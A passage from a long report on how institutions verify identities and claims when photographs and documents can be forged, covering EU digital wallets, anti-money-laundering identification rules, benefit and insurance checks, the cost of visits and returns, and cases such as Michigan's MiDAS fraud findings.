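The signed record also includes a public key for the phone. Each time the holder uses the licence, the phone signs data specific to that request, so someone who copies the licence to another phone can't use it. Someone who forges pictures of licences, such as the operator of OnlyFake, can't produce these signatures.

Many drivers don't have a mobile licence, because their state doesn't issue one or their phone can't hold it. As with an insurer's secure app, the mobile licence protects the bank only if the alternative for people without one is also hard to fake.

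### The EU digital identity wallet

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) No 910/2014* (2014), known as eIDAS and extended in 2024, requires each member state to offer its residents a digital identity wallet by 24 December 2026. The wallet is a phone app that holds signed versions of documents such as an identity card or driving licence.

Hardly any country will meet the deadline. Euronews' *EU digital wallet* (2026) reported in mid-September that only three of the 27 member states had delivered a wallet. *Where each country in Europe stands on EUDI Wallet adoption* (2026), a tracker updated on 26 October, also counts three in use, in Denmark, France and Italy. All three still had to complete formal notification to the EU, and the Danish app, which can confirm age and identity, lacks some of the functions a full wallet needs. Six more member states were running public pilots, and the other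 18 had closed pilots at most. Germany plans to launch its wallet on 2 January 2027, nine days late.

Daily Baltic's *EU digital identity wallet likely to launch in first half of 2027* (2026) reports that on 2 December Gatis Ozols, a senior Latvian official, said practically no country would meet the deadline. The European Commission was still working on the certification rules, and Latvia expected its own wallet in the first half of 2027. His statement is compatible with the count of three, because an installable app may still fall short of the legal requirements.

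Countries' wallets also have to work with each other. Biometric Update's *EU Commission doubtful all member states will be able launch EUDI wallets* reports that 74% of the 570 trials between participants' systems succeeded, compared with only 44% of the 101 trials against the EU's model version. Fewer than a quarter of member states took part with working wallet apps. A Spanish bank, for example, therefore can't yet count on reading a Finnish customer's wallet.

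Using a digital wallet is voluntary, and people can go on using other electronic identification, such as an identity card with a chip, according to *Digital wallet, or the European Union Digital Identity application (EUDI Wallet)* from Estonia's Information System Authority. Estonians have had such cards for years, so their banks can already ask for an issuer-signed credential.

A wallet is only as reliable as the check made when the state issues it. The EU's rules on remote enrolment, described in Biometric Update's *EU publishes Implementing Act for remote EUDI Wallet onboarding*, let a person start from an existing electronic identity with "substantial" assurance, the middle of three levels, if further remote checks raise it to "high". Somebody who passes those checks as another person could open accounts at every bank that accepts the wallet, and each bank would see a valid signature.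 The state can at least cancel that wallet once the real owner complains, which it can't do with a forged picture of a licence.

### Remote identification under the EU's anti-money-laundering rules

The wallet matters to banks because of a second law, the EU's anti-money-laundering regulation. According to A&L Goodbody's *AMLA consults on draft RTS on CDD measures and triggers*, the regulation will apply from 10 July 2027 and replace differing national KYC rules with a single set. Springlex's *Identification and verification of the identity of customers and beneficial owners* (2024) reproduces the article listing what a firm must collect from a person, including all names, place and full date of birth, and nationalities. A new EU authority, AMLA, is writing the detailed standards for checking this information.

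Under the consultation draft of February 2026, a firm that identifies a customer remotely would have to use electronic identification at the "substantial" or "high" level under eIDAS, or a related trust service (Springlex, *Article 7 Verification measures conducted on a non-face-to-face basis*, 2026). It could check the customer's passport or identity document remotely only if these were unavailable or the customer couldn't reasonably be expected to provide them. The firm would also have to be able to justify its choice to the supervisor.

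Under the fallback, the firm would have to confirm that the applicant is the person pictured in the document, secure the connection, record clear images, stop if the connection broke or doubts arose, and keep time-stamped copies that somebody could check later. Matching the applicant to the picture doesn't stop a forger who puts his own face on a false licence. The strength of the fallback depends more on how supervisors interpret the draft's general demand for "reliable and independent information sources". It is strong if they take this to mean reading the chip or asking the issuing authority, but open to generated evidence if they accept a picture of the document as the source.

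The European Banking Federation's *EBF feedback on AMLA Draft Regulatory Technical Standards* (2026) objected to ranking eIDAS methods first while they are not widely available. HSF Kramer's *2026 AML/CFT consultations* noted that the meaning of "not available" was unclear. Suppose a German customer could install the wallet in 2027 but doesn't want to. If the method counts as available to her, her bank has to refuse a photograph of her passport, and the voluntary wallet becomes hard to avoid. If it doesn't, any forger can get the bank to consider a passport photograph by saying he would rather not use the wallet.

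AMLA revised the text after receiving 325 responses. The final version is its *Draft Regulatory Technical Standards under Article 28(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1624* (2026), which covers documents, eIDAS credentials and alternative digital methods, according to Liang's *European Union sets new identity verification standards under AMLR* (2026). The Commission still has to adopt the standards, and AMLA proposes that they apply six months after they enter into force. If they enter into force after 10 January 2027, firms will have to follow the regulation for some time without the detailed standards. A bank planning for July 2027 should prepare to accept electronic identification and strengthen its document check, since it will probably need both.

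The rules will do less about accounts that are already open. Mondaq's *AMLA holds first public hearings on draft RTS* reports that firms can update existing customers' files gradually, starting with high-risk customers. An invented person who has repaid small debts on time for three years probably looks low-risk, so the bank may reach that file last.

Some honest people have neither a wallet nor a passport. The draft's introduction, which Springlex also reproduces, mentions homeless people and children without identity documents, and lets firms get the required information by "other credible means". For a child, that could be a birth certificate and checks on the parent. Electronic identification may also leave out a detail the firm needs, such as the place of birth. Springlex's *Article 32 Electronic identification means and relevant qualified trust services* would have the firm obtain it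 another way. A scanned document might supply that detail, but the signed credential would still establish the name.

### Wages and bank balances in benefit claims

A benefit agency mostly needs to know what people earn and own. British employers report each employee's pay to the tax authority on or before payday, and DWP uses those reports to adjust Universal Credit, so an employee can't hide her wages by editing a payslip. American states match unemployment claims against employers' quarterly wage reports and lists of newly hired workers. The quarterly figures can be months old, so the lists are the quicker way to find someone who has gone back to work while still claiming.

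These matches show that a worker with a certain name earned a certain amount, but not that the worker sent the claim. If a thief claims in a real employee's name, the claim will match her wage record. Her employer can expose the fraud if it answers when the state asks why she left. Criminals can also register a company, report wages for employees who don't exist, and then claim that it laid them off. Catching these frauds requires checking the claimant's identity or the employer as well as the wages.

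A correct record can still produce a wrong payment. Universal Credit is based on income over monthly periods, and some people's payday fell close to the boundary. When a weekend made payday a day or two earlier, two months' wages could fall in one period and none in the next. The system then treated them as having doubled their income, even though their employers had reported the right amounts on the right dates. Four working mothers challenged this, and in 2020 the Court of Appeal in England ruled that DWP's failure to correct the problem was irrational.

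Wage reports don't cover savings, which DWP has had to ask claimants about. The Public Authorities (Fraud, Error and Recovery) Act 2025 lets DWP require banks to look for accounts that receive certain benefits and appear to break the rules for them. The power initially covers Universal Credit, Pension Credit and Employment and Support Allowance, and it excludes the state pension. People with more than £16,000 of savings generally can't get Universal Credit, so a bank might report a claimant whose balance is £25,000. The other main target is signs that a claimant has been abroad for longer than the rules allow.

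The government expected the Act to save about £1.5 billion over five years, somewhat under £1 billion of it from the bank checks. The checks would therefore save less than £200 million a year on average, under 4% of the £5.4 billion that Universal Credit lost to fraud in 2025–26. A check for high balances doesn't reveal undeclared earnings that the claimant has already spent, and it can miss savings spread across banks. A claimant with £9,000 at each of two banks is £2,000 over the limit, but neither bank holds more than £9,000.

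Privacy campaigners, including Big Brother Watch, objected that banks would search the accounts of millions of people who aren't suspected of anything, only because they receive a benefit. They also feared wrongful investigations. A balance can be high for a lawful reason, since some lump sums, such as injury compensation, don't for a time count towards the limit. Someone who manages a disabled relative's money may also hold the relative's benefit in an account linked to her own name.

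Ministers replied that DWP gets no direct access to bank accounts, that banks may not pass on records of what people spend, and that a match is not a finding of fraud. An official has to look into the case before DWP changes a payment, and an independent person reviews how the department uses the power. These limits address the fear that officials will read people's bank statements, and partly address the fear of mistakes, but not the objection that banks search accounts without suspicion. Whether quite modest savings would justify the measure depends on how intrusive one considers a computer search by one's own bank.

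### Records for insurance claims and refunds

Insurers and shops have no single register to check, but other businesses often hold useful records. In the simplest case, an insurer that doubts a receipt for a £900 laptop can ask the shop whether it sold a laptop with that serial number on that day. This catches invented purchases and also helps honest customers who have lost their receipts, since they no longer have a reason to fake new ones. It doesn't work for gifts, cash purchases from a market stall, or shops that have closed.

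For car damage, a repairer can show which parts he ordered and what he found when he removed the bumper. He saw the car itself, so his account doesn't depend on photos that could be faked. But he also makes money from the job, so he may bill for a new door and repair the old one, or agree with the owner to include an earlier scrape. The parts supplier's delivery record can expose the false bill for the door, unless he orders one and returns it for a credit, but it can't show that the scrape was already there.

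Many newer cars save their speed and braking for the few seconds around a crash, and some insurers offer policies with a device or app that records journeys. If a driver reports that somebody hit her parked car at three o'clock, a record of it doing 30 miles an hour at that moment contradicts her account. Crash recorders generally save data only after a sudden change in speed, so a slow scrape in a car park may not be recorded, and older cars have no recorder. The data also doesn't show who was driving, so it could lead an insurer to identify the wrong driver.

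Couriers usually weigh and scan parcels. Suppose a shop sends a 1.1 kg kettle in packaging that weighs 300 g, and the customer says the box was empty. If the last depot recorded 1.4 kg, the kettle was probably still in the box there. Somebody could have stolen it between the depot and the door, so the weight alone doesn't prove the customer lied. The method also works on returns, because a 300 g parcel can't contain the kettle.

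A broken vase weighs the same as a whole one, so a courier's scale can't verify the most common kind of photographic claim, that an item arrived damaged. The scale may also fail to show that a pair of earrings is missing, because they may weigh less than its margin of error. A dishonest seller can put a brick in the box to match the expected weight, so a marketplace that accepts weights from sellers should be as wary of those weights as of buyers' photographs.

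Pictures taken before a loss can show that a dent, a stain or a missing roof tile is new. They are most useful when the institution or another company took them, as with aerial photographs of houses or a hire firm's pictures at handover. Pictures the customer sent are weaker evidence because he could have faked those too.

### A hail claim checked against three records

Suppose a car owner whose cover began on 1 June claims £2,400 for hail damage on 14 June and sends photographs of a dented bonnet. The insurer can obtain the weather record for his address, the repairer's order for a new bonnet, and a report from another insurer's engineer, who inspected the car on 2 March after a minor collision and found the bonnet undamaged.

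| False story | Weather on 14 June | Inspection on 2 March | Order for a new bonnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| The bonnet is undamaged and he edited the photographs | Exposes it only if no hail fell | Doesn't help | Its absence exposes him, if the repairer is honest |
| The dents date from 2023 | Exposes it only if no hail fell | Exposes it | Doesn't help |
| Hail fell in April, before his cover began | Exposes it only if no hail fell in June | Doesn't help | Doesn't help |
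| He made the dents with a hammer | Exposes it only if no hail fell | Doesn't help | Doesn't help |
| The repairer bills for a bonnet he never fits | Exposes it only if no hail fell | Doesn't help | Doesn't help without the supplier's record |

The weather record is a weaker check than its place in every row suggests, because a cheat can read the news and choose a day when hail did fall. The inspection and the order each rule out one story regardless of the weather. If hail fell at the claimant's address in both April and June, none of the three records can show which storm caused the damage.

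The weather record can also wrongly contradict honest claims. Hail may fall on one street and miss the next, weather stations are often miles apart, and radar detects hail in the cloud better than on the ground. Suppose an insurer receives 1,000 hail claims, of which 50 are false, and ten of the false claims name a day without hail. If the record wrongly shows no hail for 2% of the 950 honest claims, it contradicts 19 honest claims and ten false ones, so only about a third of the contradicted claims are false. When the record contradicts a claim, the insurer should first ask the owner where the car was parked, since it may have been at work, and whether he is sure of the date.

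If the engineer overlooked old dents in the March inspection, a cheat could pass them off as new. If he recorded another car's dents by mistake, the insurer might refuse a true claim. The insurer should therefore look at his photographs before relying on his notes.

The parts order is the check most likely to be missing. Repairers can push many hail dents out from behind without replacing the panel, so a genuine repair may involve no parts. An owner who takes the £2,400 in cash and keeps driving with a dented bonnet never visits a repairer. The insurer then has the weather record and the March report, which together rule out the 2023 dents. But if hail did fall that day, they can't show that the photograph was edited.

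## When to bring back visits, returned goods and paper originals

If the owner in the hail example takes the £2,400 in cash and never goes to a repairer, the insurer can still send somebody to check whether the bonnet is dented. If the photo was faked, the visitor will find no dent, however good the editing. Insurers gave up most of these visits to save money, so before bringing them back they need to know how many false claims the visits must stop to cover their cost.

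### What a visit has to save

Suppose an adjuster costs an insurer £300 a day, including the car. If she makes three or four visits a day, each one costs £75 to £100. If she instead writes 15 to 20 estimates a day from photographs, each one costs £15 to £20. A visit therefore costs £55 to £85 more than a photo estimate, and £70 is a reasonable middle figure.

If a visit costs £70 and the adjuster always notices when the damage in a photograph is fake, each fake £2,000 claim she visits saves £2,000. Visits then break even when 3.5% of the claims she visits are fake (£70 / £2,000). The break-even rate is 14% for £500 claims and 0.7% for £10,000 claims.

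Few insurers have reason to think that 3.5% of all their claims are fake, but the share among flagged claims can be much higher. The detector in the earlier example catches 90% of fakes and wrongly flags 5% of genuine claims, so when 1% of claims are fake, about 15% of the claims it flags are fake. The table applies this detector to 10,000 claims of £2,000 each.

| Claims the adjuster visits | Visits | Extra cost | Fakes exposed | Payouts avoided |
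|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged claims only | 585 | £41,000 | 90 | £180,000 |
| Flagged claims and a random 5% of the rest | 1,056 | £74,000 | 90 or 91 | £181,000 |
| All claims | 10,000 | £700,000 | 100 | £200,000 |

Extending visits from flagged claims to all claims costs another £659,000 and saves another £20,000. If only 0.1% of claims are fake, even visits to flagged claims lose money, because they cost about £36,000 and save £18,000. They would then save more than they cost only for payouts above about £4,000.

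Several things push the break-even rate above 3.5%. If the owner has a real £800 dent and edits the photograph to make it look like £2,000 of damage, the visit saves only £1,200 and the rate rises to 5.8%. If he made the dent with a hammer, the adjuster will probably see a real dent and save nothing. Visiting a distant farm may take the adjuster's whole day, which raises the extra cost to about £280 and the rate to 14%. But if an insurer never visits distant farms, their owners can send fake photographs without risking a visit.

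The customer also has to wait in for the adjuster. If that costs £40 in lost time, the full extra cost is £110 and the break-even rate is 5.5%. Insurers tend to leave out the customer's time because they don't pay for it.

Withdrawn claims are easy to misread. Suppose an insurer announces visits to 1,000 claimants, and 30 of them drop claims of £2,000 each. The insurer could record £60,000 of prevented fraud. But if ten of the 30 were honest people who couldn't get a morning off work, the insurer owed £20,000 of that money. Counting every withdrawal as prevented fraud makes a check look more effective when it also deters honest claimants.

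However, the table does not include deterrence, and the share of fake claims may rise. The random sample described earlier would show whether that share is approaching 3.5%, since 1,000 inspections would find about 10 fakes at a rate of 1% and about 35 at 3.5%.

### Returned goods and paper originals

Asking for the goods back is a shop's equivalent of a visit. Suppose a prepaid label and a few minutes of inspection cost £12, and the returned item is worth nothing. Returns then save money on a £40 vase only if more than 30% of claims are false. For a £500 set of bedding, the threshold is 2.4%. This may be why Boll & Branch, which sells $489 duvet sets, is considering inspecting goods at its warehouse before it pays refunds (Digiday, *brands battle a surge of AI-driven return fraud*, 2026). Bogg Bag often lets customers keep defective totes because they are large and expensive to ship, but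 it now wants the bag back when the defect looks suspicious.

According to Practical Ecommerce, a policy generally makes no sense if it costs more than the fraud it prevents, such as one that costs $100,000 and prevents $30,000 of fraud. The cost includes the time staff spend on people who are annoyed at having to pack up broken glass.

A return also works as a check only if someone receives the box and opens it. Digiday reports that people use AI to make fake receipts showing that they dropped off a parcel at UPS or the US postal service, so a retailer that refunds on proof of posting is still relying on an image that can be faked. Some claimants say they no longer have the goods. One customer complained that a $600 pair of trainers had arrived scuffed and stained. When asked for a video, the customer said there was glass in the box and they had thrown the shoes away, which may have been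 true. A shop can avoid some of these disputes by telling every customer, in its first reply, to keep the item until the claim is settled.

Paper originals are weaker evidence than they used to be. Anyone who can generate an invoice can print it, so an ordinary invoice sent by post proves little more than a scan. Paper helps when it has a feature that a home printer can't reproduce, such as the raised lettering on a driving licence, and somebody who knows the feature handles it. It also helps when the institution keeps or stamps the original, so the owner can't use the same receipt at a second insurer. Many shops email their receipts, so there is no paper original to ask for.

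A document can also show that somebody met the claimant. In some fraud reviews, the University of Maryland Global Campus may ask a student for a notarized form, photo identification, a live selfie, a birth certificate and a signed Social Security card, according to Federal Student Aid's *Best Practices for Institutions to Prevent FAFSA Fraud* (2026). A notary checks a person's identity and watches them sign, and the college can call the notary to confirm this. That makes the form stronger evidence than the birth certificate, which a fraudster may have stolen or printed.

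### Who gives up

Each of these checks adds friction, meaning time, travel, delay or paperwork for claimants. The economists Albert Nichols and Richard Zeckhauser argued in 1982 that friction can help a benefit system direct money to people who need it more. A three-hour queue costs a well-paid person more in lost earnings than it costs someone without a job, so the better-off person stays away. On this view, better targeting can justify wasting everyone's time.

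Deshpande and Li (2019), in *Who Is Screened Out?*, studied the effects of friction in areas where the US Social Security Administration had closed local offices, which help people apply for disability benefits. Applications in the surrounding areas fell by 10% and the number of people receiving the benefit fell by 16%, and both declines lasted. The declines were largest among people with moderately severe conditions and people with little education.

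The number of recipients falls proportionally more than the number of applications, the opposite of what the ordeal argument implies. Suppose 1,000 people near an office used to apply and 500 got the benefit. After the closure, 900 apply and 420 get it. If officials judged the remaining applicants as before, 80 of the 100 who gave up would have qualified, compared with half of all applicants. Some of the 80 may instead have applied without help and been turned down because they filled in the forms badly, but they still lost the benefit.

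In an appendix, Deshpande and Li show that Nichols and Zeckhauser's own model can produce this result, depending on who finds applying hardest. If the main burden is time, that is high earners. If the main burden is understanding the forms, it is people with less education, who are often the people the benefit is for.

Deshpande and Li also found that crowding at neighbouring offices seemed to matter more than the longer journey. An agency that brings back visits without hiring staff therefore makes the process harder for everyone who uses the office, including people who live nearby.

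Evidence from food benefits is more favourable to ordeals. Finkelstein and Notowidigdo (2019), in *Take-up and Targeting*, ran an experiment with 30,000 elderly Americans who were probably eligible for SNAP, the federal food benefit, but hadn't enrolled. Within nine months, 6% of those left alone had enrolled, compared with 11% of those sent a letter saying they were probably eligible and 18% of those who were also offered help with the application. People who enrolled because of the letter or the help were less sick and received lower benefits than the average person who enrolled without either. The obstacles had been keeping out people with somewhat less need, as Nichols and Zeckhauser would expect.

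Finkelstein and Notowidigdo find their results consistent with needier people having more trouble acting in their own interest, in which case the neediest may stay out even when offered help. They don't conclude that the obstacles were useful. Everyone in the experiment was probably eligible, so the 12 extra people in every 100 who enrolled with help had been missing money they were legally entitled to.

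Both studies are about need, but an institution checking for fakes cares about honesty. Friction screens out fraud only if it is harder on cheats than on honest people, which is the same condition that made photographs useful. A visit meets that condition when someone claims for damage to an undamaged car. A queue mostly doesn't, because a professional fraudster can wait in it as part of the job. Long forms are the worst of the three now that a language model can fill them in, as in the Minnesota housing fraud.

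### Telephone claims to Social Security

In March 2025 the Social Security Administration, which pays American retirement and disability benefits, announced that people could no longer make claims by telephone and would have to prove their identity online or at an office. About a week later it narrowed the ban to retirement, survivor and family claims. Then it dropped the ban, and from 14 April people could claim by phone while software checked for signs of fraud. PLANADVISER's *Amid Some Confusion, Social Security Begins Use of New Anti-Fraud Measures* reports that only claimants with irregularities would have to prove their identity in person. The agency expected that it might flag 70,000 of 4.5 million phone claims a year, or 1.6%, according to The Signal's *Social Security set to improve phone claim processing* (2025).

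The changes followed a series of false statements about phone fraud. An engineer at DOGE, the Trump administration's cost-cutting team, said on television that fraudsters made 40% of the calls to change bank details. Government Executive's *DOGE went looking for phone fraud at SSA* (2025) explains that the agency's actual figure was that 40% of direct-deposit fraud involved phone calls. The share of calls made by fraudsters could be far lower. If fraudsters changed 1,000 people's bank details in a year, 400 of them by phone, and a million genuine customers phoned to change theirs, fraudsters would have made 0.04% of the calls.

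According to an internal document that Government Executive describes, the new software flagged under 1% of more than 110,000 phone claims, and two claims had a high probability of fraud. An internal memo, released later and reproduced in the Social Security Administration's *Strengthening Identity Assurance* (2025), puts that second number at zero. To run the check, staff had to hold each claim for up to three working days. According to the memo, this cut local offices' ability to process phone retirement claims on time by 25%, during a year of record new retirement claims. More than 140,000 retirement claims had been waiting over 60 days, although the surge in claims must account for some of that backlog.

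The memo proposed that staff process claims without waiting and refer any that the software later flagged to a specialist unit. The commissioner's decision is dated 15 May, and the agency dropped the hold that month.

These results can't show that phone fraud was rare, since the software may have missed some. But even if it missed many, finding two suspects didn't justify delaying 110,000 claims for up to three days each. The agency would have learned more by calling back a few hundred randomly chosen claimants, or asking them to come in, and it could have paid the rest on time.

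The agency kept its stricter rules for changing bank details by phone, where the evidence of fraud was stronger. Callers need a one-time code from their online account or must visit an office. Between 29 March and 26 April, over 20,000 people's requests failed a security check, and up to 72% of those people didn't try again. Nextgov/FCW's *SSA changes phone fraud policies after finding very little fraud* (2025) quotes a spokesperson who called the drop-off "a strong indicator that many attempts may not have been legitimate" and estimated the savings at $19.9 million.

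Not trying again is a weak indicator of fraud. A fraudster who can't get the code gives up, but so may an 85-year-old widow who has no online account and lives an hour from the nearest office. The agency could have told the two apart by writing to a few hundred of the people who didn't try again, at the addresses it already had, and asking whether they had phoned.

### Identity checks for student aid

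In June 2025 the US Education Department told colleges to check the identity of certain first-time applicants for federal aid, about 125,000 of them that summer. Each student had to show a valid government photo ID to a college official, in person or on a live video call, and the college had to keep a copy, according to Biometric Update's *US Dept of Education launches crackdown on student aid fraud*. The department says it identified almost 150,000 suspect identities in the first week.

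The amount of fraud the rule stopped is disputed. The department claimed more than $1 billion nationally and later put the figure for California at more than $171 million. Jory Hadsell, an executive at the state's community college system, told CalMatters that the rule had made no difference there because most colleges were already asking students to show identification on Zoom. The head of N2N, which sells fraud-detection software to the colleges, said there was "no basis for those numbers" and estimated that his product had stopped over $34 million. LAist's *California community colleges crack down on fake students stealing financial aid* (2026) reports both objections, along with a fall in thefts of federal and state aid from the colleges, from about $6.5 million in the first three months of 2025 to about $1.8 million in the spring of 2026. The colleges also added better filters and new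 software over that period, so it is not known how much of the fall came from checking faces against licences.

The number of real students the rule put off is even less certain. CC Daily's *ED's plan to weed out fake student aid applications* (2026), written for community colleges, reports that after the department brought in a company in autumn 2025 to choose whom to flag, only 0.4% of flagged students were legitimate and went on to prove their identity. The department expects its system to catch very few real students, and this figure seems to support that.

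But the 0.4% leaves out real students who never finished the check. Of every 100,000 people flagged, 400 proved who they were. If a quarter of the real students gave up, 133 of 533 lost their aid. If four in five gave up, 1,600 of 2,000 lost it. The figure is 0.4% in both cases. GradPilot's *FAFSA Fraud Checks Hit Low-Income Students the Hardest* gives a share of roughly a quarter for older checks, but those mostly concerned family income, and GradPilot is a commercial site rather than a research body. Colleges could find out how many real students gave up by following up a random sample of the people who didn't finish, perhaps through the high schools they listed.

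Federal Student Aid's *FAFSA Real-Time Fraud Detection* (2026) describes the four risk levels used by the software that has screened applications since April 2026. Low-risk applicants notice nothing. For moderate-risk applicants, the college receives a note but doesn't have to act. High-risk applicants get the live camera check. The department doesn't offer that check to the highest-risk group, and real students in that group have to go through a college.

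The camera check has to be done in one sitting on a phone or tablet. Federal Student Aid's *Real-Time FAFSA Fraud Detection and Identity Confirmation* (2026) says that an applicant can't use a laptop camera but can borrow someone else's phone. If her passport is at her mother's house, she can still submit the form, but the department rejects it until her college confirms who she is. If she has been admitted and asks for help, the college must offer her a way to prove her identity without travelling to campus.

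The department also ran the new software on forms people had submitted before April and flagged about 300,000 for further checks. LAist's *Some Cal State students got financial aid decisions a lot later* (2026) reports that the updated fraud protections delayed aid notices by several weeks. A student choosing between colleges may need the notice to know which one she can afford.

A college that pays aid to a fraudster has to return the money, even if nothing about the application looked wrong at the time, but it owes nothing when a real student gives up. Colleges therefore have good reason to ask for more documents than they need. The main limit on this is the federal rule that they must help admitted students who ask.

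Live video is a weaker check than a visit. Staff in San Diego once met an applicant on Zoom whose identity document looked valid and matched the applicant's face. But the logins were suspicious because they seemed to come from Nairobi one minute and Virginia the next. An applicant who has to come to a campus in San Diego can't complete the check from somewhere else.

### The end of refund without return in China

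In 2021, Pinduoduo, a Chinese shopping platform known for low prices, began refunding customers without asking them to return the goods. It started with perishable food, which is pointless to return, then extended the policy to everything else. Taobao and JD.com followed in December 2023, partly to stop losing customers to Pinduoduo, according to Yicai's *Chinese E-Retailers Taobao, JD.Com Follow Pinduoduo to Offer Returnless Refunds*. The platforms could order a refund without the seller's agreement, and the seller bore the loss.

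Sellers complained about refunds without returns. In Caixin's *How Refund Only and Shipping Insurance Are Undermining Merchants’ Interests* (2024), one seller said that out of 200 orders, more than 20 buyers had kept the goods and got their money back, and another 80 had returned them. KrASIA's *China’s e-commerce industry pushes back on no-return refunds* describes a woman who sold the same make-up samples on two platforms. She said that requests for refunds without returns came to about 5% of her sales on Pinduoduo, more than on Taobao. Her appeals took seven to ten days and mostly failed. Because the goods were identical, the difference probably came from the platforms' rules or customers and had little to do with quality. These sellers had a grievance, so their numbers are weak evidence about the average shop.

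Regulators summoned Pinduoduo's owner and told it to fix its refund-only policy, according to a Bloomberg report cited in the South China Morning Post's *Why Beijing has put e-commerce sector’s refund-only policy and PDD under scrutiny*. Five platforms announced changes on 22 April 2025: Taobao, JD.com, Pinduoduo, Douyin and Kuaishou (Caixin, *CX Briefing*, 2025). Under the new rules, sellers would handle refund requests themselves once the goods had arrived (Fan, *China's e-commerce giants revise consumer refund rules*, 2025).

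This moved the decision to the seller, who has more reason to be careful but no better evidence. Seven months after the announcement, Gao, the crab seller, covered her customer's 195 yuan refund herself because she had only pictures and videos to go on. Sellers of fresh food can't usefully ask for the goods back, so for them the change mostly means they can now dispute a claim.

Taobao and JD.com copied Pinduoduo because they thought shoppers were leaving for a more generous rival, which is some evidence that stricter returns reduce sales. When all five platforms tightened together, shoppers had fewer places to go, so a shop that tightens alone should expect a worse result. Boll & Branch and Bogg both told Modern Retail they worried about putting off honest customers, but neither gave a figure.

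A shop can work out how large a fall in sales would cancel the benefit of compulsory returns. Suppose it sells £1 million of goods a year and keeps 20p of each extra pound of sales after its costs. False refunds take 0.5% of sales, or £5,000, and compulsory returns would stop £4,000 of that. If sales fall by 2%, or £20,000, the shop loses the £4,000 it saved, even before postage. To find out whether sales would fall that far, it could require returns for a random half of its damage claims and compare what the two groups of customers buy over the next year.

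### Milder kinds of friction

Institutions have cheaper options than visiting every claimant or taking back every item, including delaying payment, holding a deposit, checking randomly chosen claims, and limiting people who claim repeatedly.

**Delayed payment.** Waiting helps only if fraud is likely to come to light in the meantime. Suppose a ring sends a shop 20 false claims a day for £40 each, and staff notice the pattern on the fifth day. If the shop pays at once, it loses £4,000. If it waits a week before paying, it loses nothing. But the Social Security hold delayed everybody by up to three days, and the software found almost nothing. Delay is hardest on the people with least money. Somebody with a dented car can usually drive it for another week, but somebody who has lost her wages can't put off the rent. It makes most sense to delay payments to new accounts, where the shop knows little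 about the customer, and pay established ones immediately.

**Deposits.** A deposit that the claimant loses if the claim proves false acts as a penalty. By the earlier deterrence formula, if fakes cost nothing to make and there is no other penalty, a £150 deposit on a £150 refund cuts the share of fakes the shop must catch to deter fraud from all to half. Retailers can do something similar by sending a replacement vase straight away and charging the customer's card if the broken one doesn't come back.

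California's community colleges considered a fee of up to $10 for each application, and dropped the idea as fraud fell. The fee would have cost fraud rings much more than students. At $10 an application, a ring that succeeds once in 500 tries would pay $5,000 for each success, while a student would pay $10 once. But some rings would use stolen cards, and some students don't have a card or $10 to spare. Benefit agencies can't sensibly charge deposits, because their applicants are short of money.

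**Random visits.** Visiting a random 5% of claims costs an average of £3.50 per claim, at £70 a visit. In the table above it exposes almost no extra fakes, and on its own it won't deter a rational cheat with a single £2,000 claim unless he stands to lose £38,000 if caught. But adjusting a picture until it passes a detector doesn't lower a cheat's chance of being picked. Somebody who sends 20 false claims has a 64% chance that at least one will be picked, and at 100 claims it is over 99%. If the insurer then reviews every other claim linked to the one it caught, for example by phone or bank account, random visits are quite dangerous to a fraud ring, with little trouble for other claimants.

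Random selection also avoids accusing anyone, since an adjuster can truthfully tell the owner that the computer picked his claim by chance. Staff shouldn't be able to excuse people they find agreeable, or the sample will fill up with strangers and people whose accents they dislike.

**Limits on repeat claimants.** Sucharita Kodali, an analyst at the research firm Forrester, told Modern Retail that a small percentage of fraudsters make a huge majority of false return claims, and suggested that retailers share records of them. Boll & Branch plans to check whether a customer is a first-time buyer or has a pattern of returns.

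A limit on claims paid without a return can be generous and still useful. Suppose one order in 100 arrives broken. If breakages were independent, an honest customer would have about a one in 9,000 chance of three breakages in ten orders, so a shop that pays the first two claims on a photograph and asks for the goods back on the third would trouble very few honest people. The real number will be somewhat higher, because a customer whose regular courier handles parcels carelessly will have several breakages. The shop should therefore check the courier's other deliveries before it investigates the customer.

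A limit per account gives a cheat two false refunds for each email address he invents, because opening a new account is free. Linking accounts by delivery address or payment card makes this harder, but it can also link students in one hall of residence who have never met. Treating every new customer as a suspect prevents the repeat claims but inconveniences people making their first purchase, when the shop most wants them to come back.

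## Deciding a flagged claim fairly

Detectors, records and inspections all leave an institution with claims that it doubts but has not shown to be fraudulent. In the detector example where 1% of claims were fake, about 85% of the flagged claims were honest. An institution that refuses every flagged claim therefore mostly punishes honest people, and one American state did this on a large scale.

### Michigan's automated fraud findings

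In October 2013 Michigan's unemployment agency began using MiDAS, a computer system that checked for fraud by comparing claimants' reports with their employers' wage reports. Employers reported wages by the quarter, and the system could spread them evenly over the weeks. Suppose a woman earned a total of $6,000 in January and February, lost her job and claimed benefit in March. Spread over 13 weeks, her wages come to about $460 a week, so the state would wrongly conclude that she was working while she claimed, even though both her report and her employer's were accurate.

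The system then sent her a questionnaire, often through an online account that people stopped checking once their benefits ended. If she didn't reply within ten days, or gave an answer that the system counted against her, it could record fraud without any employee looking at the case. The state demanded the benefit back plus a penalty of four times the amount, so a $3,000 overpayment became a $15,000 debt. The state could take the money from her wages and tax refunds.

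The agency later reviewed 22,427 fraud findings that the computer had made alone between 2013 and 2015, and found that 93% were wrong. A wider review, finished in 2017, found that 85% of 40,195 such findings were wrong, as were 44% of 22,589 findings in which an employee had taken some part. Adding an employee roughly halved the error rate but left it very high, possibly because staff started from the computer's conclusion. In 2022 the state agreed to pay $20 million to settle a class action, and a judge gave final approval in January 2024. That is about $450 for each of the roughly 44,000 wrong findings, though only some of the people accused shared in the settlement.

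### From a flag to a decision

The first step is to keep the file exactly as it arrived, because the claimant may need it to show that her claim is honest. *How to detect AI-generated photos in insurance claims*, an article by the software supplier Carpe, recommends storing a hash of the original and a record of when and how it arrived. Staff can then make notes on a copy. An employee who takes a screenshot of the photograph and deletes the upload may destroy the only proof that it was genuine.

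The next step is to look for evidence that doesn't depend on the file. The Financial Ombudsman Service settles disputes between British consumers and financial firms. Its early 2026 decision *DRN-5955441* describes a woman whose flat had flooded. Her builder's quotes didn't display properly, so she copied them into a Word document. Her insurer, Protector, paid for the floor but refused the rest as fraud because she had made the documents herself. She gave Protector the builder's contact details and screenshots of their messages, but the ombudsman saw no sign that it had ever contacted him. The originals and her copies listed the same works and prices. The ombudsman told Protector to reconsider the claim, pay her £500 and remove any fraud markers against her name.

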